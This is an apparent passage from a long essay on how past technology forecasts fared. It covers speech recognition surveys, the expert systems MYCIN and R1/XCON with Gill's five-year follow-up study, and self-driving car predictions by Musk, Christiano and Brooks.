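Outsiders gave earlier dates. In 2003 Moore added several predictions by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, from books published in 1990 and 1999. Kurzweil had expected people to create most text by speaking by 2009, telephones to translate between callers in the 2000s, and most interaction with computers to be by gesture and speech by 2019. In 2021 the researchers' medians for the same events were 2050, 2034 and 2050. Schreiber's *Bill Gates’ predictions about speech recognition* records that Gates, then running Microsoft, said on 1 October 1997 that within ten years speech recognition would be good enough to be "a standard part of the interface". Gates showed a prototype hand-held device with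 speech input in 2001. But in 2009, two years after his deadline, researchers still expected it to take six more years for most new PCs to have dictation.

Better accuracy alone would not have made these predictions come true. Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, surveyed the general public, who were more optimistic about the technology than the experts, yet most users still preferred typing to talking. They cited accuracy, privacy and online accessibility as the main obstacles. Pierce's remark about keyboards had held up well. Another of the twelve statements was that people would normally book flights by talking to a machine over the phone. In the 1997 survey, the median predicted date was 2007. By 2015 it had moved to 2032, and 41% of respondents answered "never", because web pages had made booking easier. A predicted date may recede in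 these surveys because engineering is slow or because people no longer want the product.

### From word counts to neural networks

The researchers' predictions were least accurate about their own methods. From the 1980s until about 2010, nearly all leading systems combined two statistical techniques. The first, the hidden Markov model, treats speech as a sequence of steps that cannot be observed directly, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Each step has a probability of producing a given slice of audio and a probability of leading to each possible next step. The program measures the audio about every 10 milliseconds and works out which sequence, and so which words, most probably produced it.

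The second technique, the n-gram, is a table of word sequences. Its builders count how often each word follows the previous one or two in a large collection of text. The recogniser then looks for the words that maximise

P(audio | words) × P(words)

where the first factor comes from the hidden Markov model and the second from the n-grams. Suppose a recording fits "a pear of shoes" twice as well as "a pair of shoes". If "a pair of shoes" is 100 times as common in text, it still wins by 50 to 1. The method involves no understanding of shoes or fruit, which is why many linguists and AI researchers doubted that it could go far.

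Neural networks are programs with very many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are right. After 2010, researchers began using them for one part of the old design, scoring how well each slice of audio fits each hidden step. Huang and colleagues explain that this let researchers keep decades of existing technology. Later "end-to-end" systems replaced the separate parts with a single network that goes straight from audio to words, trained on years' worth of recordings with transcripts.

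In the 2003 survey, 41% of respondents said that most systems would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of n-grams. By 2015 both figures were 9%, and in 2021 nobody gave that answer. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a ranking updated in March 2026, lists 74 openly available systems, and the designs it describes all use neural networks to turn sound into text. Older systems may remain in service, but few people seem to be building new ones like them.

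Pessimists also misjudged the change. *Rest in Peas* (kmaclean, 2010), a post on a speech-software forum, quotes a May 2010 essay in which the writer Robert Fortner argued that the approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end". He was largely right about the approach, but anyone who concluded that progress had ended was proved wrong almost immediately, when neural networks cut error rates sharply.

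Some recent evidence also favours Pierce, who thought a phonetic typewriter would need broad knowledge of language. Six of the ten most accurate systems in the March 2026 ranking generate their transcripts with a language model, which supplies something like that knowledge. The top-ranked system does not use one, though, so a language model is not strictly necessary.

### From telephone menus to ordinary conversation

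Deployment began with narrow tasks, as McCarthy had expected. Companies put speech recognition into automated telephone menus, where callers say one of a few predictable things, and Huang and colleagues count this as a commercial success. Attendees at the 1997 workshop had predicted that companies would adopt it to cut costs and that callers might have no choice about using it. Dictation programs served people who spoke carefully at a desk. Speech recognition then came to phones, with Apple's Siri in 2011 and voice search from Google and Microsoft, and later to smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo. The median respondent in 1997 expected voice recognition to be common in homes by 2007, but in the 2021 survey the median answer was 2022.

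*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the word error rate of leading systems at 20–30% in 2005 and about 4.4% now. The best current system gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously. In the March 2026 ranking, the best average error rate was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on long recordings such as meetings and interviews.

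These averages come from recordings that researchers chose for testing. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems, altering the recordings one factor at a time. The average error rate was 4.1% on clean English read aloud and 19.9% on clean English conversation. Simulated room echo raised the conversational rate to 31.9%, and short bursts of noise inserted between phrases raised it to 87.6%. In Japanese and Korean conversation, the same noise raised the rate above 100%, which can only happen if systems add text that nobody spoke. The systems also tended to complete sentences that the researchers had cut off partway. This is a serious fault when another program acts on the transcript, because turning "delete" into "delete all" changes the instruction.

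Accents make a large difference too. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on spontaneous speech from YouTube that people had transcribed. The lowest error rates were about 7% for Indian English, 11% for Filipino, 12% for Singaporean, 13% for Chinese, 15% for Japanese and 24% for Scottish. No single system was best for every accent. For Moroccan Arabic, even the best system got about half the words wrong.

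Comparisons with people are scarcer and give mixed results. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares a machine's transcripts with human ones, and a second person transcribed some of the same clips. The machine differed from the human reference on 5.14% of words and the second person on 2.57%, even though most of the speech was professional and well recorded. In noise, machines can do better than people. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* reviews an experiment in which OpenAI's Whisper beat native listeners in most kinds of noise but only equalled them in pub noise. Machines therefore have no single date for reaching human accuracy, since they have passed it on some recordings and are still well short of it on others.

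### Late, or by another method?

The score for a clear-path argument depends on how much the forecaster claimed. Working systems for connected speech arrived later than Reddy forecast, but they used hidden Markov models, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon were already trying when he made the forecast.

Researchers reached the larger goal, a recogniser that strangers can speak to in their own words in ordinary surroundings, by another method, at least for the speakers and conditions it handles well. Neural networks first replaced one part of the old systems, and researchers trained and tested them on recordings and scores from earlier work. But the final designs dropped both techniques that nearly half of the 2003 respondents had thought permanent. Most of the researchers in 1997 gave dates that were far too early for dictation on PCs, the goal that seemed nearly finished. Their guess of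 2020 for human accuracy, which they did not know how to reach, looks closer to the truth than the later dates researchers gave after two more rounds of disappointment.

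## Follow-up studies of installed systems: expert systems

The surveys of speech researchers could not show whether customers kept using a product after installing it. Grandon Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) examined this question for expert systems by tracing commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue to find out what had become of them by 1992. By then there had been famous prototypes, large sales forecasts and a wave of corporate enthusiasm.

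### Rules, facts and an engine

An expert system holds its knowledge as if-then rules, often hundreds or thousands of them. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of each case. Knowledge engineers get the rules by interviewing specialists. Few specialists can recite everything they know, so the engineer writes some rules, runs them on real cases and shows the specialist the results. The mistakes remind the specialist of knowledge they had left out.

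Suppose a heating engineer has supplied three rules:

1. IF the boiler is running AND the radiators are cold, THEN the water is not circulating.
2. IF the water is not circulating AND the pump is silent, THEN advise a new pump.
3. IF the water is not circulating AND the pump is silent AND the pump's fuse has blown, THEN advise a new fuse.

A householder reports a running boiler, cold radiators, a silent pump and a blown fuse. At first only rule 1 fits, so the engine applies it and adds "the water is not circulating" to its list of facts. Rules 2 and 3 then both fit. Many engines choose the more specific rule, assuming it was written for exactly this situation, so the householder buys a fuse rather than a pump.

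An engine can also work backwards from a possible conclusion, such as "advise a new pump", by finding the rules that lead to it and checking each condition with the householder.

Because the rules are separate from the engine, a programmer can add knowledge without rewriting the whole program. But a rule that was true when written may become false. If manufacturers bring out a silent pump, the system will use rule 2 to diagnose healthy pumps as faulty until someone changes the rule.

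### MYCIN: good advice that nobody used

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the microbe, so the program had to work with incomplete information. It worked backwards from possible conclusions, asking the doctor questions.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the one the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who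 had written them or that any came from a computer program.

The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, a higher share than for any of the human prescribers. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN never left a treatable microbe uncovered, whereas two specialists each did so once. The study covered only ten cases, however, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was 2 ratings out of 80. The result supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as specialists on written summaries of meningitis cases. The researchers left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

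Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter from about five years later. They had stopped active work on it in late 1978, before the meningitis results appeared in print. Two of their infection experts were leaving Stanford, money for adding knowledge to the program was hard to find, and the builders wanted to work on newer problems in computer science. They write that they could have overcome all this, but were deterred by their belief that doctors would reject the program for mundane reasons.

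Most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The builders never tried the program on a ward, so this account of how doctors would have reacted is an informed guess. MYCIN's knowledge certainly became outdated, because within five years a new generation of antibiotics that its rules did not cover had changed the treatment of several common infections.

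The same group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, to address these problems. ONCOCIN helped doctors follow experimental chemotherapy plans. It replaced a paper form that they already had to fill in. Using it took 5 to 7 minutes per patient. It went into limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981, so it counts as a pilot.

### R1: twelve mistakes and a job

R1 configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer manufacturer. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most of the machines DEC sold were one of a kind. Staff had to check that each order was complete and work out how to fit its 90 or so parts together. DEC had tried and failed to automate this with ordinary programs. *The Formative Years* (1981), by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, describes how he succeeded with rules.

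By April 1979 McDermott had a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. Judging by its mistakes on harder ones, he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed and suggested that an adequate version might take four or five months. DEC treated this as a commitment to get at least 75% of orders right by the end of September. McDermott delivered with a day and a half to spare, but he had underestimated the remaining work, because by then the program had about 750 rules, three times the original number.

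That autumn, six DEC experts checked R1's work on the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned details that the human staff did not work out. R1 went into regular use in January 1980, supervised by the person who had previously done the job.

People at DEC now expected that R1 would soon get 90% of orders right. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott divides the causes into five roughly equal groups. Two of them, bad input and misunderstandings by the person reporting, were not errors in the program, so R1 itself was wrong on about a quarter of orders. Testing had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

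One complaint shocked McDermott. About a fifth of orders lacked some necessary part, and DEC had wanted R1 largely so that it would add the missing parts. But factories built what they could and telephoned the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams for these orders were useless to them. McDermott's team changed the program to configure these orders twice, with and without the extra parts. Nobody had listed this problem as an obstacle, and it came to light only because people were using R1 in their daily work.

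### The price of keeping the rules true

DEC renamed the program XCON and formed a group of 12 people to look after it. Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside the company, reports that the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. To avoid the same difficulty with later systems, DEC set up a 14-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

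The number of rules kept growing, apart from one early rewrite that removed duplicates:

| Date | Rules in R1/XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1986 | 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The last three figures come from separate articles, so differences in counting may explain part of the apparent jump between 1986 and 1987.

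Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reviewed the project and sorted 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. About half refined what XCON already did, another 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended its job to tasks such as laying out cables. So roughly half of these rules came from changes in what DEC sold and what it wanted the program to do, rather than from finishing the original task.

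By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, XCON was correctly configuring over 97% of orders for DEC's VAX-11 machines. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* puts the savings at $25 million a year. Bobrow and colleagues also report that DEC had almost cancelled the project three times, because managers took the word "expert" literally and the early program kept making mistakes.

A year later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC had developed a new programming language for writing its successor. Separating the rules from the engine was supposed to make such changes easy. It probably did at 750 rules, when McDermott could add whole new abilities almost without touching the old rules.

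D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins interviewed British companies in the mid-1980s for *Expert systems in UK business* and judged expert systems far less onerous to maintain than large programs in COBOL, the standard business language of the time. But most of the systems they saw were simple and had taken between three months and two years of one person's time to build. XCON was at least 25 times larger, and its subject matter changed whenever DEC released a product.

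Test results did not predict which of the two prototypes would be deployed. MYCIN outscored specialists but was never deployed, while R1 was deployed despite making 12 mistakes in 50 orders. R1's advantage was its customer, DEC, which had a bottleneck it had failed to clear by other means, could fit the program into an existing job, and was willing to pay a permanent staff to keep the rules up to date.

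### What the market was supposed to be

XCON's success encouraged forecasts for the whole industry. Ken Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, reported one from the market-research firm International Resource Development. The firm expected yearly revenue from AI hardware, software and services to rise from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion within ten years, or about 61% growth a year. It also expected medical uses, where MYCIN had just stalled, to be among the fastest growing.

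According to the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, the world market for AI systems was about $900 million in 1993, when the ten-year forecast period ended. That was one-ninth of the forecast, even though expert systems had been the most successful kind of AI commercially. Gill also reports that Wall Street had been promised a $4 billion market and that the real one was an order of magnitude smaller.

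In the late 1980s, Du Pont told Time that it had 200 expert systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990, and IBM expected its 50 to double every year for the next few years. Plans like these count systems as companies build them and leave out how many will still be running later.

Forecasts only a year ahead also ran high. A trade newsletter edited by Paul Harmon gives a rare chance to check them, in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990). Harmon had projected 1989 sales for five kinds of software used to build expert systems. Four fell short:

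| Type of tool | Projected sales, 1989 | Estimated sales, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, for personal computers | 70,000 | Fewer |
| Mid-sized | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| For mainframes | 400 | 237 |
| Written in the AI language Lisp | 1,100 | 970 |
| For one specific problem | 200 | More than 200 |

In the same issue Harmon graded eleven general predictions for 1989 and counted eight as right, including that "several new" tools would come out and that the market would grow slowly. The vague predictions did well and the ones with numbers mostly failed, which is a reason to distrust any forecaster's score without checking how specific the forecasts were. Harmon's outlook for 1990 was that the AI winter, the slump in funding and sales, was over.

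Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), three consultants at the British firm Butler Cox, called expert systems a primitive technique and correctly predicted that they would not revolutionise data processing within five years. By 1987, however, Butler Cox was telling senior managers that expert systems were a business opportunity they should act on immediately.

Even the number of systems in use was uncertain. According to *Expert Systems*, a 1985–86 exhibit at the Computer Museum, industry was using several hundred. But *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its system as one of very few rule-based systems that had ever become operational. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the most experienced British companies had 8 to 12 working applications each, and that some well-known companies had yet to put one into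 business use. Presumably some people counted any program with a few rules, while others counted only systems that an organisation depended on.

### Five years after the catalogue

Gill avoided the problem of definition by starting from someone else's 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems. He located an important subset of them through a telephone survey and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

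At a constant dropout rate, one-third of systems surviving for five years would mean that about 20% of those remaining were lost each year, and half of the original systems in a little over three years.

Gill then asked why, and the answer was unexpected for a technology with such a poor reputation. The short lives of many systems could not be put down to a failure to meet technical or economic objectives. The most significant factors were managerial:

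- users did not accept the system;
- the organisation could not keep the people who had built it;
- the handover from development to maintenance went badly;
- the organisation's priorities changed.

MYCIN had faced versions of all four before it reached a ward. Most of the systems in Gill's sample had satisfied the first three premises of a clear-path argument but failed on the fourth, that people will go on using the result.

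There are reasons to be careful with this finding. The people who know most about a discontinued system are often those who built or sponsored it, and they may be more willing to blame management than their own design. Some systems may have been dropped because they were no longer needed, such as a program for diagnosing faults in a machine that the company had since scrapped. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to say how unusual the losses were, since many ordinary business programs from 1987 must also have been out of use by 1992.

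The sample is probably also biased towards success, because a catalogue of commercial applications leaves out prototypes that never reached commercial use, such as MYCIN. The one-third survival rate therefore covers only systems that had already been commercialised, and the share of all prototypes that led to lasting use must have been lower.

Technical and managerial causes are also harder to separate than they look, because maintenance involves both. An organisation that loses its only knowledge engineer has a staffing problem, but the loss is fatal to the system only because the program cannot update itself when the pumps change. DEC solved its maintenance problem with money, a training programme and a new language, and it could justify the expense because XCON saved far more than it cost. A firm with a system worth $50,000 a year could not have hired 12 people to maintain it. Gill's finding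 is better read as evidence that these programs worked when installed than as evidence that the technology was sound and the managers were to blame.

### Did the technology fail, or just change its name?

Defenders of expert systems reply that the technology was so useful that ordinary software absorbed it and people stopped noticing. The title of Phillips's (1999) thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, expresses the same complaint.

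There is good evidence that expert systems were absorbed into mainstream software. In the mid-1980s, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins met data-processing managers who regarded them as one more way of programming, useful mainly for improving conventional software. In 1987 Butler Cox predicted that they would be integrated with mainstream data processing. Harmon observed that companies were moving expert systems from specialised machines to the mainframes that ran the rest of their business, and predicted that the term would be out of use by the end of 1990. IntelliCorp, one of the best-known vendors, later moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a general method of organising software. A former investment banker who had helped another vendor raise money writes in Software Memories' *AI memories* that object-oriented programming suited IntelliCorp's product better. Banks and insurers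 still approve loans or price policies with software that keeps rules separate from the main program.

Absorption helps explain the market figures, because once rules become a feature of a larger product, nobody counts them as AI sales. But for the $8 billion forecast to have been right, this uncounted revenue would have to be about eight times what analysts found in 1993.

Relabeling does not explain Gill's result, because he checked whether people were still using individual systems, and a new label would not have made a working system look abandoned. Software companies also absorbed something narrower than enthusiasts had promised. An insurer's rule that drivers under 21 pay more is company policy, which a manager can write down in a minute. Enthusiasts in the 1980s promised to capture the judgment of experienced doctors, engineers and analysts, much of which those experts could not put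 into words.

The claims therefore fared differently. R1 was on time and was deployed in all of DEC's US assembly plants within a year of starting work, but MYCIN stalled. The AI industry did reach the forecast multibillion-dollar size, but well after 1993 and by selling neural networks, which don't need people to write their rules.

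## Public bets and scored predictions: self-driving cars

People often remember experts as wildly optimistic about self-driving cars, promising them by about 2020 and failing to deliver. Whether that is fair depends on who made the forecasts and how confident they were. Some forecasters stated dates and terms in advance and later scored themselves, whereas Gill had to work backwards from a catalogue to learn which expert systems had lasted. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet on ride services in ten American cities. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has marked his own dated predictions every January since 2019. Company executives made the best-known forecasts, usually without giving odds.

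### What the companies promised

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's CEO, made a typical clear-path argument. He said that Tesla had "all the pieces" and only needed to refine them and make sure they worked in a huge number of environments (Korosec 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He thought this would take thousands of people about two years.

In the same interview, Musk explained why other people's demonstrations proved little. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month, and wanted to bet that his software could keep a car in its lane for the length of Interstate 405 in California. Musk declined because he suspected that Hotz could make it work on that road without making it work on others. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he said. He identified the main difficulty as rare situations,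 which engineers call corner cases, and put their number at 8 billion. Musk understood the obstacles but was badly wrong about how quickly Tesla would overcome them.

Musk's timetable had been getting shorter. Korosec notes that 15 months earlier Musk had expected the technology to take five or six years. By October 2015 he was saying about three (Electrek, 2015). In January 2016 he tweeted that in about two years a Tesla owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York (Fortune, 2016).

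| Forecast made | By | What would happen | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Musk | Technology for a fully autonomous car is ready | 2019–2020 | Missed |
| October 2015 | Musk | Fully autonomous cars | Late 2018 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Musk | "Complete autonomy" in Tesla's cars | End of 2017 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Google | It sells its self-driving technology commercially | 2020 | Met on a small scale, with rides around Phoenix |
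| January 2016 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself across the country to its owner | Early 2018 | Missed |

Musk was forecasting when the technology would be ready. He expected regulators to take at least another year to approve it, and five or more in some places, so regulatory delay cannot explain why he missed his date. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that at the end of 2025, eight years after that date, Tesla's robotaxi service for paying customers in Austin still had a safety monitor in the front seat.

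Electrek also quotes Musk's advice to measure progress in AI by checking whether your predictions come closer or move further out each year. The speech researchers' dates moved further out for 12 years, while Musk's moved about two years closer in 15 months, yet Musk was far more wrong. His test works only if forecasters change their predictions because of evidence rather than enthusiasm.

Other executives did no better. Since 2017, Brooks has repeatedly shown a chart of 20 predictions by major executives. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none had come true, even late. The 18 misses are weaker evidence than 18 independent failures would be, because the companies all faced the same technical problem and would all be late if it proved harder than expected. Brooks also uses the chart to show how strong the hype was, so it is not a fair sample of opinion. Leftlane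 News' *Musk*, a trade report on the December 2015 interview, put the consensus among established carmakers at 2025 to 2030.

Executives seldom attached probabilities to these forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether a chief executive who named a year meant an even chance of success by then, a target for the staff or the best case.

### Even odds on ten cities

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. Since both sides stake the same amount at even odds, accepting such a bet shows only whether a person thinks the event is more or less than 50% likely, not the probability they give it.

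Christiano also put his chance of winning at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost because Phoenix was the only city that clearly met the terms by the deadline. Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been a reasonable estimate given the evidence in 2016. With a 35% chance of winning, a $100 bet at even odds loses $30 on average.

He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the subject. Almost everyone he talked to in technology companies and universities thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He concluded that the field had not been wildly optimistic, and that the impression that it had came from vague headlines, Musk and the prices investors paid for self-driving companies. Investors could pay those prices without much optimism. An investor who thinks a company will be worth $50 billion if its cars work,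 and nothing if they don't, can sensibly value it at $5 billion while expecting a 90% chance of failure.

This is one person's memory of conversations seven years earlier, and people who agreed with Christiano had no reason to bet against him. Still, the sceptics took his bets before the outcome was known, and their view fits the carmakers' consensus. Most likely, a few prominent executives were far more optimistic than most people close to the technology, much as the famous AI predictions of the 1950s came from a few optimists.

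The dozen lost bets all concerned the same event, so together they tested only one forecast. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. This event did not happen, so a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, one of 35% scores 0.12 and one of 10% scores 0.01. Although 10% scores best, Christiano considers it about as unreasonable as 60%, because the number of cities by a given month depended on chance events such as the pandemic. A single event cannot settle that disagreement, because testing whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, takes many forecasts about different things. Christiano says that his other predictions about AI over those years missed about equally often in both directions, and adds that readers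 should not simply believe him about his track record.

### Counting to ten

In the summer of 2023 Christiano made a new forecast with tighter terms. His median was 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had raised it from two years within a minute of posting, and told readers to treat the change as a sign of how stable the estimate was.

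The forecast pointed to early 2026, which was almost exactly right if cities with restricted access are counted. In February 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began carrying passengers in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten cities. Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported that only a limited number of people could ride in the four new cities at first. Miami was also still admitting riders from a list, so only five of the ten cities were open to anyone.

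Waymo's own announcements give later dates. It opened Miami and Orlando to everyone in April, according to its *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). Its *From the road* (2026) covers later openings. The table leaves out Orlando, which is not among the 50 largest cities.

| Open to anyone | City | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Phoenix | 1 |
| 2024 | San Francisco, Los Angeles | 3 |
| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | 5 |
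| April 2026 | Miami | 6 |
| 25 June 2026 | Nashville | 7 |
| 4 August 2026 | Dallas | 8 |
| 20 August 2026 | Houston | 9 |
| 14 October 2026 | San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | 12 |

On this count Waymo passed ten on 14 October 2026, though the date shifts slightly with the definitions. Waymo serves San Francisco and San Jose as one area, but if they count separately, the tenth city was Houston in August. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported in September that Waymo would offer rides to the general public in Las Vegas, which could make that city the tenth. In Austin and Atlanta, people book through the Uber app and can state a preference for a Waymo but may get a human driver. A strict judge might exclude both cities, which would leave ten on 14 October if Tampa, near the bottom of the top 50, is included.

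The condition came true about three years after the deadline Christiano had bet on, and six to eight months after his second forecast. Reaching ten cities took about ten and a half years from April 2016, when he gave a 60% chance of it happening within a little over seven. This counts as late under the scoring rule for clear-path arguments.

Dated announcements are a better basis for settling a bet like this than companies' totals, which can mislead. On 8 July, Waymo described its network as "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and ride, but its own posts support eight at that point, including Orlando. It may have been counting suburbs, or cities it expected to open soon. By September, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the total at 14 cities, but the three new ones began with selected riders.

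Some of Christiano's original bets were stricter and required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. The bettors would multiply the share of days when the weather allowed the cars to run by the share of commutes that began and ended inside the service area. A service that ran on 90% of days and covered half of the commutes would fail, at 45%. In 2023 his median forecast for meeting this condition was 3.5 years, or early 2027. This condition better tests whether a service is useful to the public, but it is harder to settle because press announcements don't usually include either share.

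### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks entered AI research in 1976, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots to factories. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, partly in answer to the hype of the time, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He words each prediction in one of three ways:

- NET ("no earlier than") a year means that the event will not happen before then.
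- BY a year means that it will have happened by then.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050.

Most of his predictions about self-driving cars give a "no earlier than" (NET) date. A prediction of NET 2032 is wrong only if the event happens before 2032, so it is correct even if the event never happens. This suits his purpose of testing companies that promise early dates, but it gives little indication of when he expects the technology to arrive.

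| Prediction made in January 2018 | Date | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Brooks does not accept that San Francisco's services met this in 2023 |
| The same in ten major US cities, with cars that people also drive themselves | NET 2025 | Ten cities in 2026, but with cars used only as taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | About 15 cities by September 2026 |
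| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | NET 2032 | In dispute |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Not yet due |

Each January Brooks adds comments without changing the original wording, and colours the years that have passed to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have arrived early but depends on human help that the companies do not disclose.

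Brooks admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would not exist before 2032, and it arrived eight years before that date. But Waymo's staff can see through the cars' cameras and advise the software when it cannot decide what to do, and Brooks holds that a service with this kind of human help is not what anyone meant by "driverless" in 2018. If he is right, his prediction still stands. If not, he was too pessimistic by as much as Musk was too optimistic.

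Some readers think he is bending the rules. In calvinfo's Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one complained of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that in 2024 Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement, an event that companies must report in California. Another replied that only a return to full manual control counts as a disengagement, so remote advice is left out, and that companies closely guard their figures for remote help. The critic conceded that a car that needs help every five miles, as Cruise's reportedly did, does not really drive itself. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

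Brooks's objection seems stronger about cost than about wording. His 2018 prediction does not mention remote staff, but he says that "self-driving" then implicitly meant level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, at which no human has to take over from the car, though it may be limited to certain areas and weather. A car that occasionally gets advice from a remote worker plausibly qualifies, because the worker does not take over the driving. Brooks also argues that the point of a robotaxi is to save the driver's wages, and that help every few miles reduces the saving. But if a car averages 15 miles an hour and needs half a minute of advice every five miles, the advice takes half a minute in every 20, or 2.5% of a driver's time. That alone would not ruin the business, though the estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars.

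The forum's critics also objected that Brooks judges his own predictions and gives no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration. One cited his prediction about home robots. Brooks decided that a small four-legged machine did not fulfil it, partly because the machine was unsafe around children, but the original prediction did not include that condition. Another critic preferred prediction markets, where the forecasters do not decide who was right. These complaints are fair, but the critics could make them only because Brooks had published his predictions in advance and left the wording unchanged.

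In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though overall he had been slightly too optimistic. He thought that only Waymo and Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company that Amazon owns, would decide whether driverless taxis succeed in the United States, and that Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year. Waymo passed ten, but it would have to more than triple its cities during 2027 to reach 50 before the date he predicted. He admits that he was too pessimistic about SpaceX, which increased its rocket launches faster than he foresaw.

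### The many smaller obstacles

Christiano's main lesson was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from test scores, although he doubts that reliability will hold back software work as much as driving. He also decided to give more weight to sceptical experts, who may know of barriers they cannot easily describe. He called this a small change of mind, because he had already given the event a 40% chance of not happening.

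One reader's reply to Christiano gives the best explanation of the gap. People see that a technology is on track to solve what they regard as the main obstacle to a product. Once engineers solve it, they discover many smaller problems that also need solving before anyone can use the product. Another reader cited steam engines as a precedent, recalling that inventors had modified working engines for about a century before boats used them on a large scale.

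Brooks's scorecard describes several of these smaller problems. Passengers leave doors open, and a driverless car cannot close them, so Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for such jobs. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars facing dark traffic lights sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind on replies, and waiting cars blocked junctions. On the steep street outside his house, Brooks stood in front of a Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back.

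In 2015, probably nobody would have listed open doors as an obstacle to self-driving cars. The premise that the remaining obstacles are known can therefore be false even when the big ones are on the list. A service that needs many small problems solved can also be late even if each solution is likely to be ready on time, just as any of many unlikely mishaps can delay a building.

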